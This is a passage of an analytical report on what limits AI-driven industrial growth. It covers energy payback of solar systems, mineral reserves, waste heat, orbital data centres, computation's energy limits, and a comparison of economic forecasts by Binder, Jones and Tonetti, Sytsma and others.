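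If driverless lorries do become common, roads will eventually limit them too. Driving at night, when roads are now mostly empty, might let the same motorways carry two to three times as much freight. If freight grew as fast as output, an economy that doubles every 14 months would use up that gain in about two years. It would then need new roads and ports, which take time to build.

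## Finding the limits set by energy, materials and heat

The energy needed to build new power stations limits how fast an economy can grow, while land, minerals and waste heat limit how large it can become. The limits on size could matter sooner than expected, because an economy that doubles its energy use every year will use 50 times as much within six years.

### Energy payback and the speed of growth

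Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a solar industry has capacity P and a payback time of T years. If it spends all its output on building more capacity, then

dP/dt = P/T

so it grows at a rate of 1/T and doubles every 0.69 × T years. Panels with a payback time of one year can therefore double no faster than every 8.3 months. Any energy that goes to other uses slows them down.

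In the fourth part of his series, Binder used his input-output model to calculate payback times for today's economy and for one that runs entirely on solar electricity. An industry's payback time is how long it must run to produce as much of its own product as its expansion uses up.

| | Today's energy sources | All electric, with solar panels |
|---|---|---|
| Payback time of oil and gas extraction | 6 weeks | 4 days |
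| Payback time of electricity generation | 1 month | 1.6 years |
| Payback time of machine tool manufacturing | 1 month | 1 month |
| Maximum growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

A payback time of 1.6 years limits growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy reaches only 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months, because it has to build everything else too. Electricity generation has a much shorter payback time today because builders get most of their energy directly from fuel, so building a power station takes little electricity. Neither growth rate allows for construction delays.

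The solar figure could be about a quarter higher or lower. Under somewhat different assumptions, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 0.37 for solar panels with four-hour batteries at 2023 costs, 0.61 for solar panels without batteries, and 0.50 for nuclear power at projected 2030 costs. So with present technology, fossil fuels allow faster growth than any replacement while they last.

### A power system built to last one year

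Most of the material in today's solar panels protects them from decades of weather. An economy that doubles every few months has little use for panels that last so long, so Binder designed a system to last one year. Its panels are plastic film weighing 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth of the weight of glass panels, and steel staples hold them to the ground.

At a sunny site, sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder assumes that the film turns 25% of this into electricity and that dust, heat and wiring waste a fifth of the output, leaving 40 watts. Making a square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules, or about 0.1 megajoules per watt, so the film generates as much energy as it took to make in 28 hours. Moving the electricity accounts for most of the energy the complete system requires. The table assumes that users are 1,000 kilometres away and need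 power at night.

| Part of the system | Megajoules per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 | 6.6 days |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 days |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 days |

Making the panels takes more energy here than in the previous calculation because the system needs extra panels to make up for the batteries, which lose almost half of the energy put into them.

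These figures leave out the energy needed to build the factories. That is a small omission when a factory runs for decades, but in an economy that doubles within weeks, most factories are only a few weeks old. If growth is g per day, the full payback time in days is

T = 10.4 + 154g

The number 154 is the sum of contributions from every manufacturing step. Each contribution is the step's direct payback time multiplied by its break-even time, which is how long the factory must run before as much energy has passed through it as went into building it. Aluminium smelting contributes the most, with a direct payback time of about 3 days and a break-even time of 16 days. Setting g = 1/T gives growth of 0.054 per day, so the system doubles in 13 days. Construction and processing delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. For factories as capital-intensive as today's, Binder calculates a doubling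 time of 32 days before delays.

Nobody has built such a system, and several of its parts are unproven. The film uses perovskites, crystals that absorb light in very thin layers. Stacked perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but Binder needs mass-produced film that is 25% efficient and survives a year outdoors. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests and would have to last a year, or 8,760 hours. The design also assumes abundant robot labour and lorries that run around the clock. Anthropic's model Claude helped design the system and estimate the size of its factories, so independent engineers should check those estimates before anyone relies on them.

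Even if the design works, the 16-day limit applies only to the energy system. Binder finds that free energy would raise the economy's maximum growth rate from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Robots and chips need even longer supply chains. The calculation is good evidence that energy need not prevent an economy from doubling within months, but it doesn't justify forecasting doubling within weeks.

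### How much energy the land could supply

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of primary energy, while about 27,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the land. At 40 watts per square metre, panels on all 149 million square kilometres of land would deliver about 6,000 terawatts. That is 300 times today's primary energy use and 1,600 times today's electricity generation.

The practical limit is lower, because 40 watts per square metre is the yield of a sunny site and people need land for farms, forests and homes. A 100-terawatt system would cover 1.7% of Earth's land, an area slightly larger than Algeria. A petawatt system would cover 17%, about the area of North America.

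Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could increase energy production around 3,000-fold, to 60 petawatts. That would require panels across the oceans and far better cells, since covering the whole planet at 40 watts per square metre would give only 20 petawatts.

### Reserves, resources and the minerals for solar power

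Mining statistics distinguish reserves from resources. Reserves are known deposits that companies could mine profitably with current technology and at current prices. Resources also include deposits too poor or too remote to mine profitably today. Reserves often grow when prices rise or companies explore. Demand that exceeds reserves therefore means higher costs and new mines, while demand that exceeds resources would be much more serious.

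Binder compared both with what his one-year solar system would need. The table gives amounts in millions of tonnes, and its last column divides the reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | Needed for 1 petawatt | Reserves | Resources | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | no figure | 60 terawatts |
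| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 | no figure | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 | at least 350 | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 terawatts |

Cesium and iodine run short first, at 60 or 70 terawatts, but neither shortage is likely to stop construction. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it costs more, and engineers can probably make perovskites without cesium. Copper is harder to avoid, and a petawatt would take 90% of the world's reserves, not counting the copper in the motors and wiring needed to use the electricity.

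These are the amounts in a system at one moment, but its panels last only a year. Once the system stopped growing, it would have to replace all of them every year. Without recycling, a 100-terawatt system would then use more iodine each year than today's total reserves. Longer-lived panels would make more sense by that stage.

### Poorer ores and scarcer oil

Miners exhaust the richest deposits first, and halving the concentration of metal in the ore doubles the rock they must process for each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore assumes that the equipment needed per tonne of metal rises in inverse proportion to that concentration. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages 0.5% today. Most copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital would take roughly another 800 million tonnes, as much as people have ever mined.

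| Size of the economy | Grade of the poorest copper ore in use | Mining equipment per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

In rock with less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains of ore. Extracting them would take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would switch to aluminium long before that. An aluminium cable is thicker than a copper one that carries the same current, but it weighs half as much, and aluminium ore is abundant. Iron, which a fast-growing economy needs most, is hardly a constraint. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two to three times as much equipment, and other ore mines 1.5 times as much, Binder's growth rate of 0.79 would fall by only about 0.02.

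Oil is a bigger problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain recoverable. Binder estimates that a third of past extraction, some 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists now. He estimates that doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including fuel for other uses during construction. A fivefold increase would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion, which is more than remains. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58.

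This estimate assumes that builders keep using oil as they did in the past, which is doubtful, because most oil powers vehicles and electric vehicles already exist. The world also has enough natural gas to build roughly eight times today's capital, and enough coal for more than that, though burning that much coal would do catastrophic damage to the climate. Running out of oil would therefore force an automated economy to change its energy supply after only one or two doublings, but it wouldn't stop growth.

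### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth's surface is 510 trillion square metres, so a petawatt of heat comes to about 2 watts per square metre. That is close to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air, and it would eventually raise the average temperature by about 1.5 °C. The 20 terawatts people use today add at most 0.04 watts per square metre.

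Fusion, fission and fossil fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A power station that turns 40% of its heat into electricity adds 2.5 watts of heat for every watt it delivers. Sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, so a solar panel adds heat only if it absorbs more light than the surface it covers. The table assumes that each square metre of panel receives 200 watts of sunlight, reflects 10% of it and produces 40 watts of electricity, which also ends up as heat.

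| Surface under the panels | Light it reflects | Heat without panels | Heat with panels | Extra heat per watt of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale desert | 30% | 140 watts | 180 watts | 1.0 watts |
| Dark soil or forest | 15% | 170 watts | 180 watts | 0.25 watts |
| Open ocean | 6% | 188 watts | 180 watts | −0.2 watts |

Generating a petawatt of solar electricity in pale deserts would add about 2 watts of heat per square metre, averaged over the Earth's surface, compared with 4.9 watts for a petawatt from fusion. Solar panels on dark ground would add only 0.5 watts, but much of that land is farmland or forest. People could offset some of the heat by making other surfaces more reflective. Fossil fuels are the worst option, because their carbon dioxide traps far more heat over time than burning them releases.

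### The "Kelvin limit"

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, 373 kelvin, and call this the Kelvin limit. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the extra heat needed is

D = P × ((373/T₀)⁴ − 1)

where P is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 121 petawatts, and T₀ is the starting temperature. Their result is about 434 petawatts. They start from 633 exajoules a year, or 20 terawatts, and let energy use grow at 15% a year. It then reaches the limit in ln(434,000/20) / 0.15, or 67 years.

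Their equations imply a starting temperature of about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), the temperature the Earth appears to have from space. Its surface averages about 288 kelvin. Starting from 288 kelvin would lower the limit to 220 petawatts but bring the date forward by only five years, because energy use growing at 15% a year doubles in less than five years.

The 15% growth rate causes a larger error. Nachtrieb and Smith apply it to all the energy humanity uses, but the rate comes from data centres, which used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. In a separate simulation, they use a rate of 2% for other demand. If data centres grew at 15% and everything else at 2%, energy use would take about 107 years to reach 434 petawatts.

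A petawatt of energy use, or 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, is a more useful threshold for planning than boiling. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the analysis, points out that the Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 373 kelvin. Total energy use would reach a petawatt in 26 years if all of it grew at 15% a year, and in about 66 years if only data centres' use did. Solar power could never heat the surface to boiling, because the Earth intercepts only about 170 petawatts of sunlight.

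An automated economy could reach a petawatt much sooner than either date. If its energy use started at 20 terawatts and grew at 0.48 a year, it would get there in about eight years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of arguments about AI and economic growth, concludes that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century, because the economy is too far from them. That is convincing for the start of such growth, but energy use on Earth could grow 30% a year for only about 15 years before it reached a petawatt. After that, growth would depend on using energy more efficiently, choosing dark ground for solar panels or moving industry into space.

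### Data centres in orbit

Satellites need no land, and their heat goes almost entirely into space. The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre* reports that the US Federal Communications Commission authorised SpaceX in November 2026 to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, and that the company plans its first launch for late 2027. Blue Origin has applied to launch 51,600, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026), and Google is planning its own constellation.

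Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that SpaceX's licence requires 100,000 satellites by November 2035 and half of the million-satellite constellation by November 2038. Each satellite will generate up to 250 kilowatts, so half a million could generate up to 125 gigawatts, about four times what all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 need. SpaceX has about 11,000 satellites in orbit now, and Amazon has suggested that launching a million could take centuries.

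The cost depends heavily on how much a satellite weighs for each kilowatt it supplies. SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, has claimed 100 kilowatts per tonne, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) uses that claim to estimate launch costs, although it lists SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellite at 2 tonnes and 100 kilowatts, which is twice as heavy per kilowatt. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates 34 to 59 kilograms for each kilowatt that reaches the computers. The table uses the launch price of $200 per kilogram that van Berkel expects from SpaceX's Starship rocket.

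| Basis | Kilograms per kilowatt | Tonnes per gigawatt | Launch cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's claim | 10 | 10,000 | $2 billion |
| Starlink V3 satellite | 20 | 20,000 | $4 billion |
| Turyshev's estimate | 34 to 59 | 34,000 to 59,000 | $7 to 12 billion |

Launches cost far more than that today. Turyshev's comparison implies a price of about $3,400 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9, which would raise even the first row's figure to $34 billion. Van Berkel estimates that building an entire one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 billion to $60 billion.

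Orbital data centres would save more by avoiding electrical equipment, cooling and buildings than by using free sunlight. Electricity for a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs about $0.6 billion a year, according to van Berkel, or $3 billion over the five-year life of a satellite. Turyshev values the avoided infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. If a satellite weighs 40 kilograms per kilowatt, its operator would break even only if building and launching it cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, before paying for communications and operations. With launches at $200 per kilogram, that leaves $50 to $800 per kilogram for the satellite itself. This may be possible, since a mass-produced car costs about $20 per kilogram, but satellite makers have little experience of production at that scale.

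Lighter designs would help. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite that fits on one Starship, with chips and radiators spread over the same area as the solar panels. If the rocket carries 200 tonnes, the satellite would weigh at most 12.5 kilograms per kilowatt, close to Musk's figure. However, nobody has built one.

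Cooling in space requires large radiators because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A perfect radiator gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is its temperature in kelvin. At 370 kelvin (97 °C), this is about 1,060 watts, so shedding 250 kilowatts takes 235 square metres of surface, or a 118-square-metre panel radiating from both sides. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports a double-sided radiator array of 110 square metres for the SpaceX satellite. At full power, that array would have to run at slightly over 100 °C.

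Turyshev allows 2,500 square metres of radiator per megawatt, or 625 square metres for 250 kilowatts. Temperature could explain much of the difference from SpaceX's figure, since a radiator at 300 kelvin gives off less than half as much heat per square metre as one at 370 kelvin. SpaceX's figure is physically possible but leaves little margin, because a cooling liquid must carry heat from the chips to the radiators, so the chips must run even hotter than the radiators.

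Van Berkel thinks satellites could run finished models but are unlikely to compete with ground data centres at training the largest ones. Training spreads one calculation over thousands of racks that constantly exchange data. In his model, the capacity between the two halves of a network of 8,000 satellites equals about 89 links if they are arranged in a flat grid and 400 if they are arranged in a cube. For 8,000 racks on the ground, it equals at least 4,000 links. Serving users needs much less communication between racks, so many companies could still use orbital computers.

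SpaceX's stated aim of adding 100 gigawatts a year would take a million tonnes of satellites at Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt. That is 5,000 Starship launches of 200 tonnes each, or about 14 a day. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it would be 55 a day. In 2025 the company launched 12 to 16 Falcon rockets a month. After five years, the satellites would burn up in the atmosphere, also at a million tonnes a year. US government scientists simulated the effects of 10,000 tonnes a year and found that the aluminium oxide particles changed temperatures in part of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 °C.

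Orbital data centres are therefore unlikely to add much to the world's computing power before 2030. In the long run they could matter a great deal, because the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts.

### The least energy a computation needs

Erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³) and T is the temperature. This is Landauer's limit. At 300 kelvin it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Davidson and colleagues assume that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, because it turns two 8-bit numbers into one and discards some intermediate results. On that assumption, one joule allows at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

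They put today's chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. That estimate is somewhat high. An Nvidia B300 performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second on 1,400 watts, or 3.6 × 10¹² per joule, so the possible improvement is closer to eight-million-fold. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ per joule, about 14 times as many as a B300.

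Chips may never get near Landauer's limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the energy efficiency of present chip technology can improve only about 200-fold, and further gains would need different kinds of hardware. But the limit applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible computers, which would avoid erasing it, could in principle use less energy, but nobody has made one that competes with ordinary chips.

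Even today's chips could provide an enormous amount of computing with enough power. A tenth of a petawatt could run about 29 billion B300s, at 3.5 kilowatts each including cooling and other overhead. These would be equivalent to 72 billion H100s in computing power. By Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing, their peak speed would match the brains of nine times the world's population. Making the chips 200 times as efficient would raise that to 1,800 times the world's population.

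Davidson and colleagues think better software could multiply the useful work from each chip by another 10¹³, but this is much more speculative than the limits on hardware. They assume that a future model, GPT-6, takes 10²⁹ operations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime, so matching human efficiency would give a gain of 10⁵. The remaining factor of 10⁸ is the midpoint of a range, from 10⁴ to 10¹², for how much more efficiently than people a system could learn with better data and a better design than the brain. No experiment has tested how much of that gain is achievable.

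## Testing the economic assumptions

Forecasts of very fast growth assume that AI and robots can do nearly all the work that people do, that industry can make them cheaply enough, that their owners reinvest a large share of the output, and that society permits it. Each assumption matters only if the earlier ones hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be about 41%.

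### How one remaining task limits output

Suppose a company with 100 employees builds houses, and each house takes one worker-day of design and one worker-day of wiring. With 50 designers and 50 electricians, it finishes 50 houses a day. Now suppose AI can design houses instantly but can't wire them. If the designers leave, the company still finishes 50 houses a day. If they all retrain as electricians, it finishes 100, and better design software can't raise that number.

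This example assumes fixed proportions, but a clever design might save some wiring. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is zero when tasks must be combined in fixed proportions. At 1 or above, unlimited output of one task is enough to make total output unlimited. For two equally important tasks, A and B, output is

Y = (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

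If σ is 0.3, r is −2.33. As A grows without limit, A^r approaches zero and Y approaches 1.35 × B. Unlimited design therefore raises output by only 35%, unless more people do the wiring.

Binder's argument assumes that people can change jobs. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can move to the remaining one. The table shows the factor by which output grows when AI does all the other tasks in unlimited quantity.

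| Elasticity | One task in 2 left, workers stay put | One task in 2 left, workers move | One task in 20 left, workers stay put | One task in 20 left, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 400 |

Binder therefore makes a cautious assumption about substitution but an optimistic one about people, because he assumes that everyone can do the last task as well as those who already do it. If only a quarter of the freed workers could, output would grow less than sixfold before the economy needed more workers. An economy that doubles every year would reach that point in two and a half years, instead of the 4.3 years it takes to grow 20-fold. Binder thinks engineers will probably have automated the last tasks by the time output has grown 20-fold, but they might have much less time than he allows.

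### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and estimate how much automation contributed to American growth between 1950 and 2023. By their count, machines did about a third of the private business sector's tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

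Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the ones they already did. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have disappeared, because the tasks people still did would have held output back.

These results depend heavily on the estimated share of automated tasks, which came from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. If automation proceeded at half the estimated rate, machines' minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical evidence for weak links is therefore much less certain than a figure like 87% suggests.

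The choice of elasticity matters too. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain from doing some tasks in unlimited quantity as

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. They suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, they report that GDP would rise by 18%, although the formula gives 19%. In a version of the paper from ten weeks earlier, Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 and got 50%.

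The formula also holds the amount of other work, machinery and buildings fixed, which keeps the gain small. In effect, it assumes that displaced office workers take no other jobs. If they all moved to manual jobs and did them equally well, a rich country would have about twice as much manual labour, and the gain would rise from 19% to 48%. If the country also had twice as many machines and buildings, output would reach 2.4 times its original level.

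Some independent evidence supports a low elasticity. Computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. Businesses evidently couldn't use cheap computing in place of most other things. But this is weaker evidence about AI that learns new tasks, because such AI would reduce the number of weak links as well as make existing computer work cheaper.

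Jones and Tonetti simulate futures in which automation spreads and workers move. If automation continues as it has across the business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. Keeping 3% of tasks human forever makes almost no difference for the first 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. The infinite result means only that the equations no longer describe a real economy by then.

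Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, reports that Jones's fastest scenario has 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour. This holds even in Jones and Tonetti's own model, where growth explodes if machines can do every task, so the dispute is mostly about timing. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around 2030, and interprets Jones's slower scenario as implying that this will happen in the 2040s or later.

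It also matters which tasks stay human. Jones and Tonetti's examples include looking after a confused patient at night, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. The first three count towards GDP, but industrial production doesn't depend on them. Binder argues that industry can expand whether or not AI replaces doctors and babysitters. Physical output could grow 20-fold while GDP grew far less, because human services would become expensive and take up most spending. A comparison of physical resources should therefore focus on the tasks industry needs. Rewiring is the most worrying of the four examples, because construction would make up about a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy.

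Weak links can also make an economy more vulnerable. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they delay the benefits of AI but may make some dangers arrive sooner, because damage to a single link, such as the financial system, can do great harm.

### How much work AI replaces now

Bayesian Investor's early date rests partly on METR's measurements of task length. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure can no longer show how fast the best models are improving.

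A long task length doesn't mean that AI can do a whole job. If a project consists of five such tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of completing each, it completes the project only about 3% of the time unless someone catches its mistakes. The tasks measured are also mostly software problems with clear goals, whereas the case for an industrial explosion most needs evidence about physical work. Bayesian Investor claims that the trend carries over to such work, citing robots with improving dexterity, but offers no comparable measurements.

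Adoption figures are an even weaker measure of how much work AI replaces. Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, but a firm counts as an adopter even if it uses AI very little. If half of all firms used AI for 2% of their working hours, it would be doing 1% of the work. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

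Output is a better test. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code seems to have raised its research output less than eightfold, which fits the idea of weak links. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher can finish only about 1.8 times as many projects. Even if coding were instant, the researcher could finish at most twice as many, unless AI also took over some of the other work.

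### What the replacements cost and how much people save

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, the review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year. In its simplest model, AI workers can do everything people do and technology stands still. Growth then exceeds 30% if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI worker and s is the share of output that people save and invest. Using Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, the review puts c at about $15,000, so a savings rate of 20% would be enough. Western countries have often saved that much.

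That cost contains two errors that roughly cancel. The review gives an H100's speed as 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, about four times the real figure. Correcting this raises the cost to $60,000 and the required savings rate to 53%. But the review also counts a system that runs day and night as one worker, though it works as many hours as about four people. Correcting both errors brings the cost back to roughly $15,000.

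Physical work also requires robots. If a $30,000 robot does the work of 3.3 people, it adds about $9,000 to the cost per worker, and the required savings rate rises from 20% to 28%. The true rate is higher still, because the formula leaves out wear on chips and machines.

Jones and Tonetti also assume that people invest 20% of output, but the economy in their model grows far more slowly. Capital starts at 2.5 times annual output, and 5% of it wears out each year, so it grows by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Even if machines did all the work, output would grow at only that rate until machines became more productive or people saved more. Investing half of output would raise growth to 15% a year.

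By contrast, 30% growth from a 20% savings rate implies that capital, including the AI workers, is worth only about eight months of output. Erdil and Besiroglu reach such a low figure by adding cheap AI workers to each machine and assuming that each addition keeps raising output substantially. With an elasticity of 0.3, the extra workers would soon have too few machines to work with. Binder's industry data imply about 15 months of output at his emergency level of utilisation. This estimate is between the other two and has the advantage of being based on what each industry actually uses.

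### Who buys the output

If robots do the work, people may not earn the wages to buy what robots make. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation think tank's critique of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, argues that production has to end in consumption. It says that if owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, factories would make far more than anyone wanted, profits would collapse, and the result would resemble China's empty "ghost cities". Rich people couldn't consume the surplus either, because someone with a hundred cars still has only 24 hours a day to drive them.

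A factory that buys robots is also a customer, so investment can keep demand high for some time. That investment makes sense only if somebody eventually wants the final product, but people's wants are far from satisfied. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. An economy that reinvested half its output and doubled every 20 months would take about five and a half years to grow tenfold.

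Demand would also depend on whether people could pay. As robots replaced workers, buying power would depend more on who owned the robots and on what governments taxed and redistributed. If nearly all the income went to a few owners, household demand might stop growing long before people had what they wanted. The foundation's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that growth would continue under every distribution of income, but it doesn't show that growth must stop.

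Rivalry between countries gives them a reason to save more, which could keep investment high even if households had little to spend. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But rivalry speeds up growth only while the rivals put expanding their industry ahead of building weapons. A country that spends 30% of its output on arms and 20% on households has only half left to reinvest, the same as a peaceful country that consumes half.

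### Whether regulation and slow adoption stop growth or delay it

Governments could forbid much of this. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could prevent a tenfold acceleration of growth, but think this would usually require lasting global cooperation and control over many separate developers. Falling training costs would make that control harder. Binder similarly argues that if one American state banned the robots, factories would move to a neighbouring state, and that if the United States gave up the robots, China could build a vastly larger industrial base.

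This argument is stronger for software than for factories. A government can't easily tell who has copied a model, but it can see a steelworks and refuse it planning permission or a grid connection. Governments can also act quickly on AI itself. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

How long a partial ban could hold depends on who stays outside it. Suppose countries with 10% of the world's industry allowed full automation while output elsewhere stayed constant. If these countries' output doubled every 14 months, it would match the rest of the world's in about 3.7 years. Countries with 1% would take almost eight years. Both estimates leave out the slow first doubling and assume that the permissive countries can get chips and machine tools. A ban that included the main suppliers of those goods could last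 much longer.

Slow adoption is the other likely source of delay. The Foundation for American Innovation expects AI to spread through the economy in a series of waves, each raising growth temporarily. It doubts that present institutions could survive growth anywhere near 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which sustained about 10% a year, but the foundation replies that China was catching up from a much lower level.

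Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a "rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AI that can do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects such AI to spread more like an influx of skilled workers than like a new machine, since it could learn a firm's existing methods. That is plausible for office work, but for physical work someone still has to make, install and insure robots.

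Delay greatly affects a comparison on a particular date. If an economy would double every year once growth began, starting five years late would leave it with 1/32 of the output it would otherwise have had at any given time. An estimate of the resources AI could command in 2040 therefore has to include adoption and regulation explicitly, even if neither changes the eventual outcome of growth.

### Why the forecasts differ

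The economist Daron Acemoglu made the lowest forecast, that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. He multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the savings on each. If AI affects about 5% of tasks and cuts their cost by 14%, productivity rises by 0.7%. Binder objects that this essentially assumes AI won't improve on its 2023 abilities for ten years, which already looks wrong. Even with the same basic approach, the result depends heavily on the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that the economists Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and got 0.7 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, compared with less than 0.1 in his estimate.

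*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2025), compares two futures up to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace any worker or researcher, and companies can run as many copies as their computers allow. Across 1,000 simulations, growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World.

Agent World assumes perfect substitution and no transition costs, so 5.8% may seem low, but the number of AI workers explains much of it. Sytsma let the number of workers per unit of computing vary by a factor of a thousand, and this ratio affected the results more than anything else. He also limited spending on computing hardware to between 0.3% and 10% of GDP.

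A 20-year average can also hide a late acceleration. If growth is 2% a year for 15 years and then 18% a year for five, the average is 5.8%. In Sytsma's simulations, growth accelerates most once AI makes up at least 90% of researchers, because new ideas then no longer depend on how many people can do research.

Sytsma's headline figure, that Agent World's economy would be 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, is an average raised by a few simulations that produce enormous economies. Growing at 5.8% a year instead of 2.0% makes an economy only about twice as large after 20 years. At Agent World's median growth rate of 4.6%, the ratio is about 1.7.

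Epoch AI's GATE model calculates how much of the economy AI can automate instead of assuming it. Investors decide how much to spend on chips and software, and the resulting computing power determines which tasks AI can do. The model therefore depends on an estimate of how much computing full automation would take, and that estimate is as uncertain as the number of equivalent workers per chip.

| Forecast | Result | Assumption that matters most |
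|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 1% of GDP over a decade | AI affects few tasks and hardly improves |
| Jones and Tonetti, business sector | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Automation continues at its historical pace |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Over 6% growth by 2030 | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
| Sytsma, Agent World | 5.8% average growth to 2045 | Computing limits the number of AI workers |
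| Foundation for American Innovation | No sustained growth of 30% | Demand and institutions limit growth |
| *Explosive growth from AI automation* | About even odds of over 30% growth this century | AI workers are cheap and replace people fully |
| Binder | Physical output doubles about yearly | Machines do all industrial work and owners reinvest the output |

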